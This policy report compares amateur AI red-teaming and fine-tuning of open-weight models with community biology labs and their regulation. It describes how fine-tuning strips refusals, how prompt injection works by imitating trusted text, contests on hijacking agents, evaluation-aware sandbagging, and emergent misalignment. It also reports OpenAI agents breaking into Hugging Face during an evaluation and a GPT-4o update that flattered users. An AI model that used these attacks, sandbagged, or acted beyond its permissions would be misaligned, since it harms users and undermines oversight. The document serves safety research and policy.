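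### What fine-tuning adds

The evidence on fine-tuning comes mainly from developers. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports this test, which assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The staff reduced refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero with little loss of general ability.

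Scores on biology tests rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing, but the altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It was also still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Further training made almost no difference to its hacking ability, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that the altered model fell short of the company's "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat.

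OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model, and Wallace and colleagues admit that a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. The absolute scores are also out of date. The study still helps separate two effects of fine-tuning. Removing refusals was easy, and a hobbyist can afford to do it. Adding new ability was expensive and achieved less, and a hobbyist would struggle to do it.

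The original models have improved greatly since then. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's new model, on a SecureBio test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while the median expert scored below 31% on questions chosen to match their specialty. Reflection AI hadn't fine-tuned the models for the test, so anyone who downloads one already has a source of expert-level answers. The test consists of written questions, though, and the laboratory trial showed how much can go wrong between a good answer and a finished experiment.

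Reflection AI rated the biological risk from its model as "Limited" because it added little to what comparable open-weight models could already do. Wallace and colleagues had used similar reasoning about gpt-oss, but they also warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step. The same warning applies to Owen, who could always say that someone else had already uploaded a similar model.

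### How well safeguards hold

Developers would like to release models that resist this kind of alteration. The most thorough review of the problem, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Tamper-resistant training can therefore only make removing them more burdensome. That could still be worthwhile, since a safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove would stop nearly every hobbyist.

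Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that a model has little to reveal once it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues describe recent experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. One team's filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. The method seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request. It is also unlikely to work as well for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

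How thoroughly developers filter training data probably matters. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets it used for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no sign that this had made the model worse at biology. Half of a very large dataset is still a lot to learn from. If developers filtered thoroughly, Owen could study how refusals break down without producing a model with much knowledge of pathogens, and he could work more safely without needing anyone's permission.

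### Accidents and misuse

Altered models have already done harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers have also found models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. None of these examples is a good-faith experiment that went wrong.

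A lack of reported accidents involving independent researchers would be weak evidence that they don't happen. Many people often modify the same open-weight model, and it may be impossible to tell whose change led to harm. Some of the thousands of text models without safeguards may have come from researchers who only wanted others to be able to check their work. Malicious users could still misuse those models.

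Good-faith testing by a large company has caused a serious incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) traced the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. In a milder case in biology, iGEM's reviewers missed a gene drive. Neither case involved an amateur, but that doesn't show that amateurs are more careful, because institutions run far more ambitious experiments.

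### Organisms and model files

A microbe can escape on someone's sleeve and multiply without help, whereas a model file does nothing until someone runs it and normally spreads only when someone deliberately copies it. Owen can contain his altered models by keeping them on a computer with no internet connection, which costs him nothing, while a biologist who moves up a biosafety level needs new equipment and training. His precautions could still fail if he left a shared folder open to the public or ran an altered model as an agent with internet access.

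After a release, the advantage reverses. An escaped organism may die out, and if it spreads, doctors may be able to treat the people it infects. A released model never weakens and can't be recalled. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at more than 3 million a month. By contrast, when outside testing found in 2025 that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version.

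A DNA supplier can also refuse a biologist's order, but nobody has that power over Owen once he has the weights. A less obvious difference is that skill is harder to pass on in biology. Techniques spread slowly because they depend on tacit knowledge, which an experienced virologist can't simply send to a beginner. Someone who works out how to remove a model's safeguards can upload the result, and everyone who downloads it gets the full benefit without learning how it was done. The only equivalent in biology is perhaps a finished organism in a tube, and even then the recipient has to know how to keep it alive.

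Tacit knowledge still offers some protection against the use of AI to make biological weapons. A person who wants to make one needs a laboratory, materials and practice, whatever an altered model tells them. Digital harms, such as abusive images and attacks on computers, have no such barrier. This may be one reason the clearest damage from altered models so far involves images. Evidence from biology labs is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a model that generates pictures or writes malicious code.

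### The three researchers

Community biologists have a good safety record, and Marta probably poses even less risk than they do. Her tests of a hosted model create nothing that could escape, and the public gets only what she publishes. The main danger is that she could reveal a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it. In 2025 that might have added little risk, since 89.6% of the participants asked in Zhang and colleagues' trial reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. But a new jailbreak becomes more useful to criminals as safeguards improve. If she applied the same method to pathogens instead of drug doses, she would also have a file of answers she ought to guard or delete.

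The record also applies to the Saturday group, as long as its altered weights stay on the server. But the group's storage is easier to breach than a community lab's. Any member with access could copy a model onto a portable drive in minutes. Because the original would stay in place, the other nine might never notice. The group should limit who can download weights, which matters more here than a second signature on each experiment.

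Community biology is a good guide to Owen's case only until he uploads something. While he measures refusals in his spare room, he is like a careful amateur working with a well-contained organism. If he publishes a model that refuses nothing, he no longer has the containment, scarce supplies and need for tacit skill that limit harm in community biology. The harm would then depend partly on whether other people had already stripped the same model's safeguards. The hundredth stripped version of an old model would change very little, but the first stripped version of a newly released leading model could give many people something they couldn't have made themselves, before anyone had time to study the risks.

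### Evidence that would change these judgments

A laboratory trial with current models would be the most useful new evidence. If beginners with AI completed the whole sequence several times as often as beginners without it, hands-on skill would no longer be much of a barrier, and releasing an altered model that helps with biology would look far more dangerous. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months and starting to design versions for experts. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

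Someone should repeat OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning test on a hobbyist's budget. Assuming a million-dollar attacker makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model, but Owen has far less to spend. If he could add dangerous abilities to a model for a few hundred dollars, as well as remove its refusals, even his private experiments would deserve closer attention. If tamper-resistant training or data filtering still worked against someone with that budget, there would be much less reason to regulate him.

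Better accident records would help in both fields. Community labs could anonymously report spills and near misses, along with the number of experiments they ran, so that researchers could calculate an accident rate instead of relying on the absence of reports. AI incident databases could note whether an altered model came from a research project and whether its maker had meant to release it. If several serious incidents were traced to good-faith uploads, the argument for reviewing altered models before release would be stronger, even if private fine-tuning still looked safe.

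## What outsiders have found, and what their reports cost

Even a small risk of harm would be hard to justify if companies and vetted evaluators would find the same flaws without unaffiliated researchers. People who favor open testing can point to many discoveries by outsiders, but an "outsider" can be a university group, a nonprofit or another company as well as someone working at home. A rule that let only vetted bodies test models would still admit most of those organizations but exclude Marta and Owen, so the case for letting them test models depends on how much people like them have found.

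### Public contests

Contests provide the largest counts of outsiders' findings. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make language models misbehave. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports that judges accepted 2,702 of their 6,384 submissions, or 42%. Those models are long out of date, but participants in later contests have made newer ones misbehave too.

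| Contest | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 | 2,702 accepted submissions |
| AI agents, results published July 2025 | Almost 2,000 | Over 62,000 successful attacks on 22 models |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | Over 5,900 | More than 600 entries |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box, September 2025 | 217 active, of 504 registered | About 34% of active players solved the last task |
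| Hijacking of AI agents, results published March 2026 | 464 | 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models |

Two of these contests tested agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules. About 3% succeeded, but participants repeatedly got every model to break every kind of rule in the contest. Some of the attacks also worked on models outside the contest. In the later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), people hid instructions in material that an agent would read while working. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored this contest. NIST notes that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

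These totals overstate the number of different flaws. The organizers of the hijacking contest removed duplicates only when the text was identical, so a slightly reworded attack counted again. Attacks also differ in difficulty. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, found that about 98% of active players in the HackerOne contest completed the introductory task, compared with 34% for the last one. Many more people can therefore break a simple safeguard than get past several layers of defense.

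A successful attack also doesn't prove that the developer had missed anything. Two contests came closer to testing that. The organizers of DEF CON's 2024 follow-up asked for flaws that the model's published documentation didn't mention, as a winner explained in an essay for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for previously undetected problems in gpt-oss-20b. Entrants could submit up to five, each with a reproducible report, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Even so, a developer's staff may know of flaws they haven't published.

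Everyone in these contests had permission to attack the models. The results are good evidence of what the public can do when a developer invites them, but weaker evidence of what people would find on their own initiative.

### Who the finders were

The contest totals don't separate professionals from amateurs, and several of the successful gpt-oss entrants had institutional backing. One of the top 20 teams came from a research group at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge*, 2025). Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, was in the top ten.

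The same contest also produced the strongest example of a discovery by unaffiliated people. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui entered a study of why models follow instructions they should ignore. They later expanded it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and published it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Ye and Cui list their affiliation on the paper as "Independent".

A model receives text with labels that show whether each part came from the user, a web page or the model's own reasoning. These labels are supposed to determine how much authority each part has. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source mainly by how the text sounds. Text from an untrusted source can therefore gain authority by imitating a trusted one.

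The researchers tested this weakness on six OpenAI models with a standard set of 313 harmful requests. The models complied with 4% or less of the plain requests, but with about 60% when the researchers exploited the weakness. When the researchers kept the same arguments but changed the style, the attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that style was the cause. Measurements of the models' internal calculations also predicted which attacks would work.

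This is more useful than another jailbreak because it explains why a whole family of attacks succeeds. Training a model to recognize particular attacks will leave the underlying weakness in place. According to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, the contest entry already included the internal measurements, so Ye and Cui seem to have had the central result before the paper with MIT. They needed an open-weight model to make those measurements. "Independent" describes their backing, and nothing in the paper suggests that they were beginners.

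Fewer cases rest on one person. The newsletter writer ndurner also won an honorable mention in the gpt-oss contest, where the judges praised the work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model does worse on purpose when it appears to recognize a test. But ndurner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* doesn't name an employer, so ndurner may or may not be unaffiliated. Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned, is a clearer case of someone from outside the field finding a real fault, though his finding concerned copied images, not a danger to anyone's safety.

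Small groups have done better in fine-tuning research. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the best-known result, which Jan Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on code that contained security holes, and the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions about other subjects. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, a hosted model, and in an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational.

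Betley's team worked outside the large developers, but its members had institutional affiliations. Truthful AI, a small nonprofit, led the project, and some co-authors were at universities. Owen could run a similar experiment on an open-weight model, so the result shows that he could study important questions, though not that people in his position have answered them.

A reviewer screening the plan for this experiment, which trained a model on faulty code, would probably have worried about hacking but would have had little reason to expect hostile answers to everyday questions. Reviewers should therefore be willing to approve experiments whose results nobody can predict, as long as the altered models stay private.

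### The cost of sorting reports

Reports from outsiders take time to read. In October 2023 Google began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products, and it received more than 140 in about a year. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reports that about one in six led a product team to make a change. That was similar to the rate in Google's other bug bounties, so even a program that works normally can receive about five reports that lead to no change for each one that leads to a change.

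Language models have since made reports much easier to write. The clearest record of the effect comes from curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. During 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a growing number of reports largely invented by chatbots. One described a crash in a function that didn't exist.

According to LWN, curl's maintainer asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

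The invented reports then almost disappeared, but the workload grew. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of submissions were confirmed vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before the flood. Nearly all submissions showed signs of AI help, and they arrived about twice as fast as in 2025. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the rewards, because the AI tools were also getting better.

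By late October 2026, curl was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) told a technical meeting that each report took between hours and days to assess, and that the better ones took longer. A maintainer can reject an invented crash quickly but has to study a real bug to decide whether an attacker could use it. The reports rarely included a fix.

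Other programs had similar trouble, and several made it harder for newcomers to take part.

| Program | Change in 2026 | What a newcomer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| curl | Ended rewards in February, moved minor reports into public view in October | Report a flaw without payment |
| Node.js | Required a record of valid reports, later lost its reward money | Contact the security team through a chat service |
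| Internet Bug Bounty | Stopped taking submissions in March | Nothing, while the pause lasts |
| Nextcloud | Suspended payments, required proof that a person had checked the report | Report a flaw without payment |
| Google's open-source program | Stopped taking reports of product flaws in October, until 2027 | Use another Google program |

Google blamed the pause on "a significant rise in automated submissions" and said the vast majority were invalid, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. That is the opposite of curl's experience in the same month, so better AI tools haven't ended bad reports everywhere. The pause doesn't cover Google's separate program for AI products, and the company continues to reward outsiders. It paid them a record $17.1 million in 2025 and has raised its top reward for Android flaws to $1.5 million,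 according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). The larger rewards are for difficult flaws that still require human expertise.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for open-source software, had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. It had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. HackerOne, which runs the fund, said that AI was changing the balance between finding and fixing flaws, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, now treats a report as spam if its sender made no effort to check it, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

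The change at Node.js, a widely used system for running programs on servers, would affect amateurs most. Its volunteers received more than 30 reports in a month, more than they could handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set a minimum score based on the quality of a person's earlier reports. This is fairer than requiring an employer, since anyone can earn a good score. Newcomers could still send a limited number of reports at first, but the project ended that in February. Beginners now have to build a record elsewhere first, and fewer reporting programs are open to them.

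All these examples concern faults in software, and reports about a model's behavior take different work to check. If Marta sends her exact prompts, the developer can run them a hundred times overnight and count the dangerous answers, without working out how an attacker might reach a faulty line of code. But someone who knows about drugs still has to decide which answers are dangerous, and a person with an AI agent could easily send thousands of transcripts. A good reporting form would reduce the sorting, but someone with that knowledge would still have to judge the answers.

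Ten reports a day can overwhelm a few maintainers, some of them volunteers, but a frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue can hire people to read them. The work of sorting reports is a good reason for developers to set standards for them, but a weak reason to refuse reports from people with no institutional affiliation.

curl's latest response may suit AI companies too. Over 90% of its recent submissions were below high severity, and Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that people should now post those publicly, where anyone can help to assess them. Only the serious ones stay private. A developer could do the same with minor flaws in a model, such as poor advice that no attacker could exploit, and keep working jailbreaks confidential.

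### AI agents as testers

Companies can also run such tests themselves. Google's agents have found bugs that had been in code for years (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Anthropic scans important open-source projects with its own models, and curl joined that program in the fall. The scanner's first email, on November 5, listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg thought that other people with similar tools would probably have found the same flaws if curl hadn't joined (2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

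Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of November 14, 2026 that his team considered five of the 45 findings confirmed and almost all the rest ordinary bugs. Another 25 findings arrived in early December. The scanner had therefore taken over some of the searching that outsiders do, but curl's maintainers still had to sort the results. An amateur who only runs a standard tool on well-known software now adds very little, because a company can run it first and on a larger scale.

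Developers are also automating tests of models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes red teaming by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. Ye and colleagues also had a model write their attack texts, so the repetitive part of their work needed no human. But people came up with the idea that models might confuse one source with another, and there is less evidence that agents can supply such ideas. Ye and colleagues also cite research from 2025 in which human red teamers routinely broke models that had near-perfect scores on standard safety tests. This is a reason not to rely on fixed tests, but some automated attacks that adapt to the model did about as well as the humans.

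A direct comparison would give stronger evidence. A developer could run its automated testers and a public contest on the same new model, then count the serious flaws that only one of them found. If the contest found almost no serious flaws that the automated testers missed, the case for letting amateurs probe hosted models would be much weaker.

AI also makes amateurs more capable. In 2026 curl has accepted code from more first-time authors than in any earlier year, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of December 5, 2026 that AI is clearly part of the explanation. In October he had complained that some contributors didn't seem to understand the changes their agents had written. The project now limits every contributor, whether or not they use AI, to two open proposed changes at a time. An AI developer could use a similar limit to control floods of reports without asking people where they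 work.

### What community labs have produced

Community biology labs have produced more tools and training than discoveries. Their best-known product is Opentrons, an inexpensive open-source robot that automates lab work, which began at Genspace. According to Mehlman and colleagues, it raised well over $100,000 on Kickstarter, 125% of its goal. They also list a protein for vegan cheese and bacteria engineered to detect arsenic. The Open Insulin Project is the most ambitious example, but in 2023 Mehlman and colleagues still described cheap insulin as its aim.

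For *Make your own laboratory*, Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany between 2020 and 2022. One Canadian member mentioned some education and some progress with devices, but no breakthroughs, and concluded that "there's not too much to show for it", though the same person still believed in the movement's potential. Organizers said progress was slow because newcomers need a lot of training before they can do sophisticated research and because money is short.

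Some of the benefits appear outside the labs. The Canadian company Amino Labs sells kits that let schoolchildren alter harmless bacteria without an experienced teacher. Kevin Chen, who helped found a community lab in Montreal, also started a company that makes cannabinoids without cannabis plants. He set up his laboratory for $3,000 and raised more than $800,000 over five years. The community lab closed its space in 2022.

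Unaffiliated AI researchers could probably discover more than this record suggests. A community biologist trying to make insulin competes with companies and universities that have far better equipment, but Marta can pay $20 a month to test the same chatbot that millions of people use. Ye and Cui went from a contest to a conference paper in about a year, while Open Insulin was still working toward its goal after eight years. Biology does suggest that training may be one of the most dependable benefits of amateur work. AI contests could provide that training, but organizers would have to follow up with participants to find out whether they learn enough to do research.

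### What a vetted-only rule would lose

A rule that let only vetted organizations test and fine-tune models would probably have allowed Betley's team, the Munich group and Holistic AI to continue. It would have endangered the work of Ye and Cui, who had no institution when they entered the contest. Their case shows that unaffiliated people can make discoveries of professional quality, but one case is too little evidence to estimate how often they do, or how long a vetted group would have taken to find the same thing.

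The loss would be smaller if vetting bodies accepted good work as proof of competence. For example, a strong contest entry could qualify someone for extra access in place of an employer's letter. Public contests would then have to stay open to everyone, or newcomers would face the same difficulty they do at Node.js.

The case for people like Marta depends more on assumption. Organizers have built large exercises around the idea that more varied testers notice different problems. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 NIST pilot that was open to all US residents and enrolled 457, and a challenge in Singapore that looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. A native speaker could plausibly catch an insult that an American engineer would miss, or a pharmacist could catch a dangerous dose. But these exercises can't show that variety made the difference unless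 specialists test the same models for comparison.

That experiment would be cheap. A developer could give 20 pharmacists and 20 of its own testers the same medical chatbot for a week, then ask doctors to rate the flaws without knowing who had found them. Developers could also ask people who report flaws whether an employer or university supports their work, and publish the share of useful reports that come from people without that support.

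## What regulation did to community biology labs

People who hold the four positions also disagree about how strict rules affect amateurs. Advocates of restriction expect the rules to make amateur work safer, while supporters of self-governance expect them to end the work or lead amateurs to hide it. Community biology offers a rough test because Germany, Britain, Canada and the United States have regulated much the same hobby very differently.

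The table shows what each country requires before someone outside an institution can do the simplest genetic engineering, such as making harmless bacteria glow.

| Country | Before the work starts | At home | Main official contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Notify the authorities, equip a suitable laboratory, appoint a qualified project leader | Illegal, with fines of up to €50,000 | State genetic engineering offices |
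| Britain | Assess the risks, set up a safety committee, notify the regulator, pay £538 | Illegal without a notification | Health and Safety Executive |
| Canada | Usually nothing, though officials offer guidance | Usually allowed | Public Health Agency of Canada |
| United States | Usually nothing, unless the lab has federal funding | Usually allowed | FBI |

Most of the evidence about the first three countries comes from Eireiner's interviews with 7 British, 8 German and 8 Canadian DIY biologists. She found them at networking events, in community labs and through other interviewees. She warns that this favored outgoing, well-connected people and may have underrepresented those who work alone or at home. This limitation is serious here because someone who hid an experiment, or gave up when they saw the paperwork, was unlikely to attend a conference. Her study is good evidence about how rules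 affected people who stayed in the movement, but much weaker evidence about people who left or never joined.

### Germany's ban on genetic engineering at home

Section 8 of Germany's Genetic Engineering Act allows people to make or handle genetically modified organisms only in suitable laboratories that the authorities supervise, under a project leader with the right expertise. The rule depends on the technique, so it covers even a beginner's kit with a harmless strain of bacteria.

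On January 25, 2017, Germany's federal government published a warning about genetic engineering kits, most of which came from North America. SynBioBeta translates its title as "Genetic engineering with biology kits: simple, but potentially criminal". German states have published their own versions. Gewerbeaufsicht Niedersachsen's *„Do-it-yourself“ Biologie*, from the trade inspectorate of Lower Saxony, warns that using a kit outside an approved kind of laboratory can bring a fine of up to €50,000 under section 38 of the Genetic Engineering Act. If modified organisms get out, section 39 allows up to three years in prison. Regierungspräsidien Baden-Württemberg's *Biologiebaukästen* adds that a court can impose a fine instead of a prison sentence.

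Gizmodo reported that the 2017 warning shocked DIY biologists, and quoted Todd Kuiken as saying he had never before heard of a government singling them out. The article conflated the two penalties, implying that using a kit could lead to prison, but under the state notices the prison sentence applies only to a release.

The article also referred to "licensed" facilities, a common description that overstates the requirement for simple work. The state of Saxony explains in its guidance that some facilities need a license, while others only have to notify or register. Research at S1, the lowest German safety level, requires a single notification, according to *Modifizierte Regelungen für den Betrieb gentechnischer Anlange nach Sicherheitsstufe S1* (2025), an entry in parliament's lobbying register from the Leibniz-Gemeinschaft, an association of research institutes. But the laboratory must then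 keep very extensive records.

The association wants lighter rules for S1, and so does the German chemists' society (GDCh). In its *Stellungnahme Gentechnikrecht 2025* (2025), the society argues that ordinary laboratory notebooks are enough at this level, and that officials could then pay more attention to riskier work. If research institutes with administrative staff find the paperwork excessive, it will be a greater burden for a volunteer lab.

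Two months after the warning, German authorities found bacteria that can cause disease, some of them resistant to several antibiotics, in a kit from The Odin, Josiah Zayner's company. The kit was supposed to contain only a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. In *Risk related to the use of ‘do-it-yourself’ CRISPR-associated gene engineering kit* (2017), the European Union's disease control agency (ECDC) judged the danger to healthy users low and the overall risk very low. But ECDC also noted that the producer had declared the kit safe for home use, so even a careful customer would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The episode is a better argument for inspecting what companies sell than for banning what customers do with it, because inspectors could have found the same bacteria in a country that allows people to use the kits at home.

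German amateurs seem to have adapted to the law by doing less genetic engineering. Most of the Germans Eireiner interviewed were content with the restrictions, and several said their projects didn't need genetic engineering. Some of the largest groups work on mushrooms, sustainable farming and hardware, and organize online or meet in parks, pubs and gardens. The movement was still growing. Its members had thought hard about safety and often gave her long lists of possible accidents and ways to prevent them. She connects this concern for safety to Germany's precautionary tradition, so it may come from the culture that produced the law as much as from the law itself.

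The law also pushed some people toward supervised labs. In April 2016 a biologist who posted on the DIYbio mailing list as ukitel (2016) worked out that even a kit for glowing bacteria would require an S1 laboratory, and concluded that a community lab was the only legal option. In Munich, the community lab bio.kitchen opened in 2018, affiliated with the Technical University.

Some evidence suggests that regulation can also drive people away from shared labs, where others could watch and advise them. One German organizer told Eireiner that a lot of activity happens at home, and that anyone who tries to create a shared space soon faces "thousands" of requirements that cost too much to meet. Eireiner also found that Canadians talked openly about their home laboratories, while some people in Germany and Britain avoided the subject. Those who avoided it may have been hiding illegal experiments,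 but they may equally have had no home laboratory or feared that a neighbor would misunderstand a legal one.

### Britain's notification system

Britain lets a community lab do genetic engineering if it notifies the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?* sorts the work into four classes, from no or negligible risk (class 1) to high risk (class 4). For a lab that wants to do class 1 work in a new place, the procedure is as follows:

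1. The lab assesses the risks, with help from its safety committee, and decides which class the work belongs to.
2. It sends HSE a premises notification and the fee, which is £538 according to HSE's *Do I need to pay a fee?*.
3. HSE checks that the information is complete and acknowledges it within 10 days. The lab can then start.
4. HSE gives final clearance within 45 days.

Further class 1 projects in the same place need no notification. A lab's first class 2 project carries a £1,074 fee and normally a 45-day wait. Class 3 and 4 projects need HSE's consent, which can take 90 days. Labs must also report any accident in which a significant, unintended release endangers people or the environment. American community labs have no equivalent duty, which is one reason the evidence for their safety is an absence of reports.

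The volunteers at London Biohackspace, a lab in a tiny basement room of a shared workshop, had to work out for themselves what the law required. London Hackspace's *Biohacking/Genetic modification/Regulations 2000 summary* goes through the regulations then in force clause by clause. The lab needed a risk assessment kept for ten years, a publicly available emergency plan, a bench resistant to acids and solvents, and an on-site autoclave (a steam sterilizer). The notification had to name the "employee" responsible for safety and describe that person's training, although the lab was a members' group run by volunteers.

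HSE registered the lab as GM Centre 3266 in March 2015, and Chamary, in *Welcome to Gene Club*, called it the first in the country where anyone could try genetic engineering. Darren Nesbeth, a synthetic biologist at University College London, told Chamary that the safety panel the lab needed gave it a framework equivalent to a university's. This is the clearest case in the four countries of a legal duty raising amateurs to a professional standard, although it concerns a single lab and Nesbeth was one of its advisers.

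Most of the British interviewees had never heard from a regulator. The few who had were organizers, and they praised the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for answering quickly. HSE doesn't keep in regular touch with DIY biologists and learns about them partly from academics who study them. A policy official spent an evening at one lab while the government was reviewing its rules after Brexit. The organizer said the official left "not scared".

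### Canada's summits

Canada licenses work with organisms that cause human disease. Most community labs use only lower-risk organisms, and for that work the Public Health Agency of Canada relies on guidance and personal contact. It invited DIY biologists from across the country to summits in 2016 and 2020. One participant told Eireiner that officials had noticed a growing number of unregulated labs and wanted to find out how much of a threat they were. The groups presented their work, and the agency stayed in contact afterward.

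Canadians viewed their regulator more warmly than the other two nationalities viewed theirs. The summits also introduced organizers to each other, and newcomers said help from experienced organizers had been invaluable. Britain held no such event, and most interviewees there weren't in regular touch with any other British group. Some asked Eireiner whether she knew of one.

Eireiner didn't measure accidents, so it's unclear whether good relations with the agency made the labs safer. Some of the praise was for leaving people alone. One Canadian said the agency had done a good job because it hadn't added regulations. A few members worried about visitors who knew little about biosafety, but these members still opposed new rules. The summits took only a couple of meetings and produced a group of people who knew whom to call at the agency and were willing to do so.

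### Raids, outreach and gaps in the United States

The FBI first responded to amateur biology with surveillance and raids. The surveillance began after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and, according to Mehlman and colleagues, agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 on suspicion of dangerous chemicals. The best-known target was Steve Kurtz, an artist who kept harmless bacteria for exhibitions about biotechnology. Prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, not with terrorism, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

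The FBI set up a directorate for weapons of mass destruction in 2006, with an outreach program for synthetic biology under a special agent, Edward You. From 2009, the FBI sent observers to amateurs' meetings and labs. It also organized annual conferences with safety training and sponsored iGEM. Some labs began to tell agents about their events and experiments. Chamary reports that government agents at first made formal visits to BioCurious in California at least once a month.

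Outreach gave the FBI regular information from people who wanted to cooperate, which occasional raids were unlikely to do. It was also a form of surveillance, and the amateurs knew it. In 2010 Jason Bobe, a founder of DIYbio.org, joked that 30% of the people on its mailing list were spammers and the rest were law enforcement. There is no public record of the outreach preventing an attack or accident, and someone planning harm would presumably have avoided the conferences.

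Other federal agencies have limited authority over amateur biologists. Mehlman and colleagues explain that the Food and Drug Administration considers it illegal to sell unapproved gene therapies for people to use on themselves. But it can't regulate someone who uses no product or component from interstate commerce, and it might need a warrant to inspect a home. By 2023 the agency had taken no enforcement action against any individual experimenter. The Environmental Protection Agency's rules on modified microbes cover commercial work and may not apply to hobbyists.

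In 2019, California passed the only state law aimed specifically at these experimenters, in response to Zayner's attempt to alter his own muscles. The law, which the legislature approved unanimously, bans selling gene therapy kits without a label saying they are not for self-administration. But *MIT Technology Review* found no product on the market that met the law's definition of a kit.

Officials have since turned their attention back to private laboratories. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to draw up a strategy within 180 days for dangerous biological research done without federal funding, and to propose legislation where agencies lacked authority. The order mainly addressed research that makes pathogens more dangerous, which community labs don't do. The gap in oversight of private laboratories remained in August 2026.

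Two discoveries have drawn more attention to the regulatory gap. In December 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through a warehouse wall and found an unlicensed laboratory inside. In 2026 investigators found an illegal laboratory in a house in Las Vegas. The Reedley laboratory belonged to a company that sold medical tests, so it is poor evidence about community labs, which invite the public to visit and have in some cases invited the FBI too. Rules written in response to such cases could still cover community labs if legislators defined "private laboratory" broadly.

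### Why British labs closed

DIY biology in Britain peaked around 2016 and 2017, according to some of the people involved. Several labs then closed, and by 2022 only those in London and Cambridge held notifications for genetic engineering. New regulations had taken effect in October 2014, according to HSE's *Guidance on regulations* (2014), but the timing alone does not show that the duty to notify caused the decline.

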